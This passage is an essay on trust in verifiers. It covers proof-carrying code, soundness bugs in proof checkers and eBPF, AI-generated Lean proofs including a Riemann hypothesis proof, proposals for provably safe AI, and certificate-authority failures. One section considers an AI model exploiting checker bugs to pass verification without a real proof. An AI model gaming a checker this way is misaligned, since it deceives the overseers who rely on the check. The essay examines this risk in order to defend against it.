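The author sends the code and the proof together. The host computes the condition from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If somebody removes the length test in transit, the condition becomes $\mathrm{rd}(p+120)$ for packets of every length, and the old proof no longer establishes it. An attacker can change the filter unnoticed only if the changed filter still obeys the policy. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the filter or rely on a signature or outside authority.

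Necula and Lee wrote several filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha processor. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters made by any of the usual methods. Finding a proof took thousands of times longer. Lee (1996) gives 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help, but sometimes it could not finish a proof until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic. Necula later applied the method to assembly-language additions to programs written in ML, a safe high-level language.

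This division of labour suits an overseer well, because the stranger has to find the proof and the host has only the easier work of checking it. But the filters contained no loops, which make code harder to reason about. The policy also covered little besides memory, so a filter that picked out the wrong packets would have passed.

### An unsound rule

SpecialJ, a later system, compiled Java programs and produced a proof along with the machine code. To keep proofs short, it gave the host ready-made rules about Java's types, which the host took on trust. In *Precision in Practice* (2003), League, Shao and Trifonov describe a different compiler for Java and ML that preserves type information down to a low level. They also found that one of SpecialJ's proof rules was unsound.

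Such rules are easy to get wrong. For instance, a rule might let a program look up a method in one object and run it on another object of the same declared class, which is unsafe because the two objects may store their data differently. A hostile programmer could use an unsound rule to write a proof for an unsafe program, and even a bug-free checker would accept it. The fault in SpecialJ's verifier was in the rules it applied, not in the code that applied them.

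In 2001 Andrew Appel proposed foundational proof-carrying code as a remedy. The host trusts only a general logic and a description of what each machine instruction does, and anyone who wants to use a rule about Java's types has to prove it from these. This gives whoever supplies the code far more to prove, but the host no longer has to trust the program that computes verification conditions, which in SpecialJ was about 23,000 lines of C. In a talk, League set a target of roughly 1,000 trusted lines in place of more than 30,000, and admitted that the field had not reached it. Appel and his colleagues got their own trusted computing base below 2,700 lines.

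### Faults at the edge of the proof

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it along with ten other compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in these compilers.

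Some of those bugs were in CompCert, but none was in a step that the proof covered. Early versions produced wrong code because of mistakes in the unverified front end. Another bug came from the specification. CompCert sometimes tried to reserve more memory than a PowerPC instruction can express in its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor left out the field's width, so the proof, though correct, applied to a slightly different processor. Fortunately, the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected these instructions.

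After Leroy's team fixed CompCert's front end, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for cases where CompCert generated wrong code, and found none. Every other compiler they tested had errors of this kind in its middle stages, the part that CompCert's proof covers. This is some of the best evidence that a formal proof removes the faults it is supposed to remove.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or keep a service running. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs made servers crash or return wrong answers to users. The researchers found no mistakes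 in the verified protocols themselves, although such protocols are hard to get right.

These bugs were concentrated in a small part of the trusted computing base, where the verified code met the unverified code. An overseer with limited time can therefore focus on testing the proof's assumptions about everything the verified code interacts with, rather than rereading a proof that a computer has already checked.

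### A verifier that has to find its own argument

eBPF, a modern descendant of the packet filter, lets users load small programs into the core of Linux for networking, monitoring and security. Because the programs arrive without proofs, a verifier inside Linux must determine whether each one is safe by tracking the range of values that each register could hold at each step. This analysis makes the verifier far larger and more complicated than a proof checker.

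The verifier has both rejected safe programs and accepted unsafe ones. In 2020 a researcher found that it computed the wrong bounds for some 32-bit operations, so it could accept a number as a position in memory when the number was too large. An attacker could use a program accepted this way to read and overwrite the operating system's memory. Several similar bugs followed. The checker was at fault in these cases, since everyone agreed that the specification should forbid such programs and there was no proof that could be wrong.

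In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues document the opposite problem, where the verifier rejects safe programs because it cannot prove them safe. Trying to fix this can make unsoundness more likely, because each extension that supports more complex reasoning adds code that might be wrong.

Researchers have since brought proof into eBPF in two ways. Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues built a tool that translates the verifier's range calculations into logic and checks, for each new version of Linux, that the calculated range always contains the true value. Hao Sun and Zhendong Su returned to a design close to Necula and Lee's. When the verifier cannot establish that a step is safe, it requests a proof. A program outside the kernel does the difficult reasoning needed to find one, where a mistake cannot do any harm, and a small checker inside the kernel confirms the proof. Their version accepted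 most of a large set of safe programs that Linux had rejected.

### When AI writes the proofs

Necula and Lee regarded generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty. AI has made this much easier. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that uses a freely downloadable language model, without special training, to write proofs in Lean. It proved 850 of 866 tasks from three program-verification collections, at an average cost of less than ten cents per task. Before the service returns a proof, a separate tool confirms that the model has not altered the statement it was given to prove, and Lean's kernel replays the proof.

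In ten of the other 16 tasks, the model proved that the statement was false, in one case because the statement lacked a necessary precondition. So more than 1% of these specifications, which came from published test collections, had errors that made them unprovable. Failed proofs expose such errors, but they don't expose specifications that are too weak.

The overseer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, but does have to consider what the model might try. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes an honest attempt, which may contain mistakes, from a possibly malicious one, which may be designed to mislead, and the two call for different levels of checking. An AI model under pressure to satisfy a checker could produce either kind, since exploiting a bug may be easier than finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, knew of no AI agent that had tried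 this without being asked, but AI has become good at finding such bugs.

### Holes in Lean's checkers

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one argument in a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that argument, but a different bug led it to accept the faulty expression there.

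Nanoda's developer had already fixed this bug, so a current copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. This matters because the usual argument for using two checkers assumes that they will rarely accept the same bad proof. That is reasonable for accidental errors, which are unlikely to trigger two rare bugs at once, but someone who knows both bugs can build a proof that exploits both, however different they are. A third checker, lean4lean, had the kernel's bug too, because its author had copied that part of the official design.

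In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He preferred smaller kernels, with complicated features built outside them from a few axioms, so that a mistake in those features could not make a false theorem provable.

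He is probably right that Lean's kernel does too much. But de Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives a reason to keep the second checker. An AI system specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These bugs were found by deliberate search and had not led anyone to believe a false theorem, so Paulson's observation could still be literally true. But they suggest that a second checker catches most of the first one's mistakes.

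Lean's developers also built checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless that set theory is inconsistent. The set theory is slightly stronger than usual because, as Hales explains, translating a logic like Lean's requires the standard axioms plus a series of extremely large infinite sets.

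Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, but con-leche still depends on the compiler and runtime used to run it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to appear in both languages' compilers. Wheeler used two compilers for the same reason.

The software around a checker can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying the blue tick of a checked proof next to a very short and meaningless argument for Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was in a function for cutting pieces out of text, not in the kernel's logic. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version people later used to compile the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

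### What computers checked in the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes Xena, published four questions to ask about any theorem supposedly proved in Lean. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Is the proof valid, judging by more than the compiler's output? He had AI-generated code particularly in mind. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in a joint statement the day after the release.

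The first question was unusually easy to answer because Alpöge used the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had vetted long before, instead of writing his own. On the second question, the dozens of people who compiled the library obtained the same exported file.

The third question matters because in a library of that size a familiar name could easily refer to something unfamiliar. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library and found that they were the same.

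To answer the fourth, people ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, a plain list of definitions and logical steps in which nothing can run as a program. Malicious code hidden in the original files could have interfered with Lean as it compiled them, but not with a checker reading this list. The export was about 62 gigabytes, according to Sutherland. Nanoda accepted it, as did an up-to-date copy of con-leche, which took a little over three minutes on a large computer. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted the compiled files one by one. According to the joint statement, Lean's official kernel, con-ron and several checkers from other groups also accepted the proof.

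Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the five main theorems, which include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The list matters because Lean lets an author assume a difficult step as an axiom, and a kernel will accept a proof that rests on it. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared thousands of Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, to check that nobody had altered the definitions.

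His log includes some failures. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Lean4lean ran out of steps on five modules and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. In both cases a checker failed to accept something valid, which is a failure of completeness, not soundness. These failures caused some delay but gave no reason to doubt the theorem.

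Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Claude wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The proof is correct, and the strength of the evidence for it does not depend on trusting Claude. The reliability of con-leche rests on a proof that Lean's official kernel accepted, people wrote the kernel and nanoda, and other people ran the checks on their own machines. A hidden flaw would have had to get past all of this. The evidence would have been much weaker than it looked if it had consisted only of Claude's opinion at each point.

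### What a reader still has to read

Someone who wants to be sure what the checkers verified has to read the statement. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $s$ is a complex number. The function is zero at every negative even number, so the statement has to exclude those. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition happens to give it one there. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formulation of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib would be trivially false if that value were zero. Two other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current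 statement excludes the point anyway with the condition $s \neq 1$.

The statement also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which a careful reader might want to examine too. Fukui describes a way to test this without reading the definition. Sutherland connected the theorem to formal proofs that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities about whole numbers. Jeffrey Lagarias's version is that, for every $n \geq 1$,

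$$\sigma(n) \leq H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, and $H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$. For $n = 6$, the left side is 12 and the right side is about 12.8. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, it would be an odd coincidence for the resulting statement to imply an inequality that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the real one.

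The other four theorems need more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that, of the twenty or so lines that state the results, three about Dirichlet L-functions come from the release and not from Mathlib. Two of these three need a strict inequality. If the inequality allowed equality, the statement would cover zeros that exist off the critical line, and it would be false. That mistake would have shown up, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that made the statement too weak would not have.

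Understanding why the theorem is true takes far more work. Fukui reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered the argument when he released it. Within a week, other people had posted a version of about 113,000 lines, roughly 150 times shorter than the original, and someone had written a 265-page guide that still left thirteen of the necessary facts unproved. An overseer can use the theorem without such an explanation, but mathematicians need one to apply its methods elsewhere.

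Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority, since the believer has not studied the proof. This is true for most people, but because anyone can rerun the checks, believers take much less on trust than if they relied on a referee's opinion of a long paper.

Few theorems have a statement as easy to check as the Riemann hypothesis. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Buzzard looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements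 on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a related problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean may quietly replace a faulty argument with a different one that works. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof published with it. They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. These findings don't cast doubt on a formal theorem whose statement is right, but they mean that a Lean proof is no evidence for the written argument that accompanies it. A reader who plans to build on that argument still has to check it.

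### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programs have no equivalent of Mathlib's vetted statements, so somebody has to decide what to prove about each one. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this work with the verification of seL4, a small operating-system core, which took 20 person-years.

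The proven properties are narrow. For one RISC-V library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. This is a much stronger result than ordinary testing can give, because it covers every input within the limit, including any an attacker might choose. Memory errors are also among the most common flaws that attackers use to break into computers.

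But the guarantee for that library does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or uses of the library that the test programs leave out. It also does not show that the library computes the right answer. A compression library could lose half the data in every file without a memory error. An overseer who hears only that a library is "formally verified" could easily assume that the guarantee covers all of these things. The record of CompCert and the distributed systems suggests checking the stated limits and the code that calls the library most carefully.

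Even so, 123 libraries is a lot for a field where verifying one operating-system kernel used to take years. Now that proofs take so much less effort, choosing good specifications will probably take up a larger share of the work.

### Governing AI with proofs

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending this approach to AI in general. They start from the premise that nobody, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. People would write down the requirements that an AI system must meet. Powerful AI would then search for a program and a proof that the program meets them, and computers would run only programs that came with such a proof. People would not need to understand or trust the AI that found the proof, because a simple checker could verify the proof.

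It is difficult to prove properties of large neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore hoped to use AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about. They also wanted hardware that could prove it was following its rules. A machine for making DNA, for instance, might block dangerous sequences, and it would be built to stop working if anyone tampered with it.

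David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The world model corresponds to the description of the processor in the packet filter example, and the specification corresponds to the rule about memory.

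Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this comparison does not hold outside software. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only if the symbols describe the world accurately. Engineers can describe a processor well enough because they designed it to behave predictably. Nobody has as accurate a model of a human body, let alone of a city's response to a new virus. Even if the laws of physics were known perfectly, a prediction would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are usually impossible to get. Dickson did not expect AI to overcome this soon.

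He also pointed out that a recipient cannot check a guarantee about a physical object the way a host checks proof-carrying code. A host needs only the packet filter and its proof, but the buyer of a supposedly safe DNA machine cannot tell from a file whether the machine on the bench matches the design or has been altered since. Someone has to keep inspecting the machine. The buyer then relies on the inspector's attestation, and so has to trust people again, which the proof was meant to make unnecessary.

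Defenders of the approach, including Omohundro, reply that a useful proof does not need a complete model of the world. A bridge engineer assumes a load heavier than any likely traffic, without predicting each lorry's movements. A world model can likewise allow for every outcome that might be possible instead of predicting the one that will occur. Designers can also simplify systems to make them easier to verify, and add a monitor that switches the AI to a safe backup whenever events depart from the model. Proofs about locks, chips and networks also require much less biology than proofs about a virus.

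This answers Dickson for some systems but not for the ones he was most worried about. A very cautious model may allow for so many outcomes that nothing useful is provably safe, as happens on a small scale when the eBPF verifier rejects programs it cannot analyze. A less cautious model may leave out the thing that goes wrong. If a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million under the model, but the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in some important way, the overall risk could be as high as about 1%. CompCert's proof was accurate, but it relied on a processor description that was missing one detail, even though the processor had a published manual.

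Tegmark and Omohundro claim that a simple checker is enough to control a much more intelligent AI. In 2026, the checkers themselves turned out to have bugs that AI could find, although developers fixed them quickly and verified replacements now exist. Proofs also became easy to find sooner than many people expected. Neither development helps people specify what counts as harm. *Asking the Right Question (2026)*, which recommends formal methods for overseeing AI, expects informal expert review to fall behind as AI-generated arguments become harder for people to follow. But it doubts that people can hand over deciding what they want, because knowing that may be inseparable from being human.

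## Certificate authorities and paid auditors

A proof can show that a program obeys a rule, but not that a web server belongs to a particular bank. Certificate authorities look into that question and report the answer, and the people who rely on their reports cannot recheck them. Most authorities sell certificates for profit, and they pay their own auditors. Their record therefore includes break-ins, careless delegation and conflicts of interest, which are rare in the record of proof checkers.

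### How a browser comes to trust a website

Suppose a customer opens her bank's website in a café. Whoever runs the café's network could send her to a copy of the site and collect her password. To prevent this, the bank's server presents a certificate that ties a public key to the bank's domain name. The browser checks that the certificate names the right site and has not expired, and that the server holds the matching private key. It must then determine whether to trust the certificate's signer.

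To do this, the browser follows the signatures upwards. An intermediate authority usually signs the site's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate's. The browser accepts the chain if the root authority is in its **root store**, a list that comes with the browser or the operating system. Root authorities keep their signing keys offline most of the time and leave everyday signing to intermediates, so that a thief who steals an intermediate's key does not also get the root's.

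Here the customer is the overseer, the website is the system and the authority is the verifier. Hardly anyone has looked at their own root store, and in practice people leave the choice of verifiers to Apple, Google, Microsoft or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. These organisations cannot watch every authority at work, so they rely on auditors. Serrano, Hadan and Camp (2019), in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, describe the conditions for joining a root store. An authority has to follow the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers write standards together, and keep submitting reports from an independent auditor that it hires itself.

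Before issuing an ordinary certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, for example by asking them to put a certain file on the site. A swindler who registers a name that looks like the bank's can therefore get a valid certificate for it. For a more expensive kind, the extended validation certificate, the authority must also check the applicant's legal identity.

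### Why the weakest authority matters most

Choosing a certificate authority carefully does little to protect a bank's customers, because their browsers accept a certificate for the bank's name from any authority in the root store. An attacker needs to deceive, bribe or break into only one of those authorities.

When a system needs the approval of two verifiers, the second can catch what the first misses. A website needs the approval of only one, so every authority added to the root store increases the risk. Serrano and colleagues counted 57 organisations in Mozilla's programme in February 2019. If each had an independent 1% chance of issuing a harmful certificate in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

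$$1 - 0.99^{57} \approx 44\%.$$

The certificate standard allows limits on which names an authority may vouch for, so a Dutch authority could be confined to names ending in .nl. Few root stores or authorities use these limits, mainly for practical and business reasons, although Microsoft restricts government authorities to their own countries' domains. Serrano and colleagues also cite research which found that people need only a small fraction of the huge number of authorities their browsers trust.

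Since 2017, a domain's owner has been able to publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it, and every authority has to check that list first. This prevents honest mistakes, but it relies on the issuing authority to do the check, which a hacked authority can skip and a careless one may get wrong. Serrano and colleagues found 14 incidents in which authorities broke this rule when issuing certificates, nine of them because of software bugs.

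The incentives are also poor because of what economists call moral hazard. If an authority cuts corners, most of the harm falls on people who visit other companies' websites, not on the authority or its customers.

### DigiNotar and the certificates nobody could list

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites and for many Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs how an intruder took over DigiNotar in 2011.

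The intruder attacked DigiNotar over the network, which let him bypass its strong physical security. To reach the servers that issued certificates, staff had to get through a locked outer room and a pair of interlocking doors, then pass a hand scanner and enter a code. On 17 June the intruder broke into the company's public web servers, at least one of which had a known vulnerability. By 1 July he had tunnelled through other machines to the certificate servers, and on 10 July he issued his first false certificate. Investigators eventually identified 531, including one that covered every Google subdomain.

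DigiNotar's staff discovered the break-in on 19 July, when they repaired a routine test that checked issued certificates against the office's records. They revoked the false certificates they could find, hired a security firm and, by the end of the month, believed that they had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises their failure to tell customers and the authorities promptly. They had also missed the false Google certificate, which somebody used in August to intercept the traffic of people who thought they were connected to Google. The interception affected about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

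A Gmail user raised the alarm on 28 August by posting a warning from his Chrome browser on a support forum. Chrome rejected the certificate because Google had built into the browser a list of the keys accepted for certifying its own sites, a protection that visitors to most other sites didn't have. An ordinary browser check would have accepted the certificate because a trusted authority had signed it.

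Browsers could also check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, but this did not catch certificates that DigiNotar did not know it had issued. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates that appeared in its records. This blocked all the remaining false certificates at once in browsers that checked with the server.

Nobody could make a complete list of DigiNotar's bad certificates, so the company could not save itself by revoking them. It had stored its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and he had altered or deleted records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues warn that the absence of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

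The certificate authority, DigiNotar, failed first. Root stores kept it on their lists of trusted authorities for 40 days after its staff knew about the intrusion, because nobody had told the people who ran the stores. DigiNotar had passed the audits it needed, which Serrano and colleagues find strange, given its weak administrator passwords, unpatched software and lack of antivirus protection. An auditor cannot foresee a break-in, but these weaknesses had probably been there for some time.

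### How Certificate Transparency works

DigiNotar's collapse helped persuade browser makers that they needed a record of certificates that no authority could alter. In 2013, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a design for one called Certificate Transparency.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several public logs run by independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day. The authority includes these timestamps in the finished certificate. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs.

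The logs are built so that their operators cannot remove or change an entry without being detected. A log computes a hash of each certificate. It then hashes each neighbouring pair of hashes together, and repeats this with the results until only one hash is left. Changing any certificate would change this final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of $2^{30}$ entries, about a billion, the operator has to supply only 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

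Anyone can check these proofs without trusting the operator. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. To catch this, people who watch the log have to compare the final hashes they received.

Programs called monitors read every new entry and look for particular names. If a monitor finds a new certificate for the bank's domain, it can alert the bank, but only the bank knows whether it asked for that certificate. If it didn't, the bank can ask the authority to revoke the certificate and can report the authority to the root stores.

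If an intruder like DigiNotar's left his Google certificate out of the logs, browsers that require timestamps would therefore reject it. If he logged it, Google would have a chance to see it, but the certificate would work until somebody noticed and browsers stopped accepting it. That might be long enough to read a good deal of email. Certificate Transparency detects false certificates but does not prevent authorities from issuing them. It also doesn't protect programs that don't require timestamps.

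### Eighteen months in the public logs

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that tells devices where to find websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Someone who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, might have been able to impersonate the service and see which websites people were looking up.

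Fina attributed the certificates to internal testing and said that someone had entered the wrong address. Several of the certificates named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", or websites that did not exist. Fina had still signed them with its real keys, without checking that it controlled the address. The failure was again at the authority, this time because of carelessness rather than a break-in.

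The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody raised a public alarm until about 18 months after the first one. Cloudflare itself runs logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. It also produced more alerts about Cloudflare's own names than the staff could review, so the company had not turned alerts on for every domain.

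Even after outsiders noticed, the warning took two days to reach the right people. A post appeared on a technology forum on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for security researchers, and staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report*, a message to a public mailing list, that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare contacted Fina and Microsoft within about an hour and a half. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

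Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said that it had kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Fortunately, Apple, Mozilla, Android and Chrome did not include Fina in their root stores, although Microsoft did. It was also lucky that Fina had logged the certificates, because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged.

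A public log is useful only if somebody has a reason to read it, can pick out the entries that matter and knows whom to contact about them. Cloudflare was about as well placed as any company to do this.

### Symantec and the partners nobody checked

Symantec was one of the world's largest certificate authorities and owned brands including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In 2015 Google discovered that Thawte had issued a certificate for a Google domain without permission. Symantec at first reported issuing 23 test certificates for other people's domains. After Google found more, Symantec raised the figure to 164 certificates for 76 real domains, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had registered.

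Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record of the authority's failures, traces the practice back to 2009. Some Symantec product testers could request certificates that nobody reviewed. Staff who checked applicants also skipped some steps when a request came from a colleague.

The more serious problem concerned four outside companies, CrossCert, Certisign, Certisur and CertSuperior, which Symantec allowed to check applicants on its behalf. Browsers trusted the resulting certificates as if Symantec had done the checking. None of the four had passed the audit required to issue extended validation certificates, but all were able to issue them and three did. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported more improper test certificates, and the investigation led to CrossCert.

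Symantec had some automatic checks on the certificates themselves. But to find out whether its partners were checking applicants properly, it relied entirely on reports from the partners' auditors. According to Mozilla, CrossCert's audits did not cover everything they should have, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. Symantec's own auditor, KPMG, did not notice either. In its answers to Mozilla, *Questions for Symantec*, Symantec explains that KPMG had looked at whether Symantec had received the partners' audit reports, what opinions those reports gave and how Symantec planned to fix any problems. Both companies overlooked that some required audits were missing.

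Someone who visited a site that CrossCert had approved was therefore relying on a chain of checks. The browser maker relied on KPMG's report about Symantec, KPMG looked at Symantec's file of reports about CrossCert, and CrossCert's auditor had examined only part of CrossCert's work. The failure was in Symantec's supervision of its partners. In Maurer's terms, Symantec had earned trust as an issuer of certificates, and browsers were also treating it as a good judge of other issuers.

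A similar failure had occurred two years earlier. According to SSLMate, which sells certificate monitoring, the Chinese authority CNNIC gave an unrestricted intermediate certificate to a company called MCS Holdings, which had none of the technical systems an authority needs. MCS used it to forge certificates for Google.

The auditors did catch some of Symantec's problems. In their 2015 reports, they mentioned that unauthorised employees could issue certificates, that staff had failed to review system logs, and that Symantec lacked valid audits for three of the five outside companies that ran intermediates under its GeoTrust brand. Mozilla received these reports and raised no objection, so it later decided that punishing Symantec for those findings alone would be unfair. One outside company, UniCredit, went on issuing faulty certificates for months in 2016 without a proper audit, and issued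 another after Symantec had told it to stop.

Symantec submitted separate audits for each half of 2016. The first set repeated many of the previous year's criticisms, while the second was mostly clean. Mozilla suspected that Symantec had split the year to avoid a critical report covering all of it. None of these audits mentioned the missing audits of Symantec's partners.

### What audits catch and what they miss

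Three notorious cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Serrano and colleagues went through more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Mozilla's public bug tracker, and identified 379 incidents between 2001 and January 2019. The most common type, at 146 incidents, was a certificate with incorrect or badly formatted information, which is usually much less dangerous than a false certificate. They also recorded the cause of each incident and whether the authority had reported it without prompting. These were some of the main causes:

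| Cause | Incidents | Reported by the authority itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | 91 | 24 |
| Misunderstood or unknown rule | 69 | 8 |
| Business decision or testing | 52 | 5 |
| Human error | 37 | 9 |
| Inadequate check of the applicant | 24 | 4 |
| Poor security | 15 | 2 |

In most of the 52 business cases, the authority knew the rule and broke it because that suited its business. Authorities reported about a quarter of the incidents caused by software bugs but only a tenth of the business cases. Overall, they reported 67 of the 379 incidents, or 18%.

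The figures are a better measure of detection than of how often authorities fail. The count rose from 2 incidents in 2013 to 135 in 2017, largely because public logs and automatic checking tools had made faults much easier to find. A later study, *PKI Incident Reporting Trends*, collected 597 reports from the same bug tracker up to the end of 2021. Neither count includes incidents that no one discovered.

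Twenty-five of the 379 incidents involved audit reports that were wrong, misleading, late or missing, and the authority disclosed only one of these itself. The auditor was mainly to blame in seven incidents. That count may understate the problem, because an auditor's mistake comes to light only when somebody else finds what the auditor missed.

For example, in 2015 the Chinese authority WoSign let anyone who controlled part of a website get a certificate for the whole of it. A researcher used this flaw to get one for GitHub, which hosts many programmers' code. WoSign did not tell Mozilla, and the flaw did not appear in WoSign's next audit. Mozilla later stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

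Auditors also miss things because they work from samples. If an authority issues ten bad certificates and an auditor examines a random 3% of everything it issued, the auditor has only a 26% chance of seeing any of them. A computer can now check every certificate in the public logs for badly formatted fields, so auditors add little there. They are more useful for checking things the logs don't record, such as who can enter the server room or whether anyone installs security updates. DigiNotar failed in this area despite its audits.

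Serrano and colleagues point out that an auditor who reports serious misconduct can lose a paying client, because browsers may then remove the certificate authority from their root stores. They do not claim that auditors commonly hide misconduct for this reason, and their data could not settle the question. Settling it would require changing how auditors get paid and seeing whether their reports changed.

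### Removal as a penalty

Browser makers can put an authority out of business by removing it from their root stores. They are reluctant to do so because removal also breaks every website that uses the authority's certificates.

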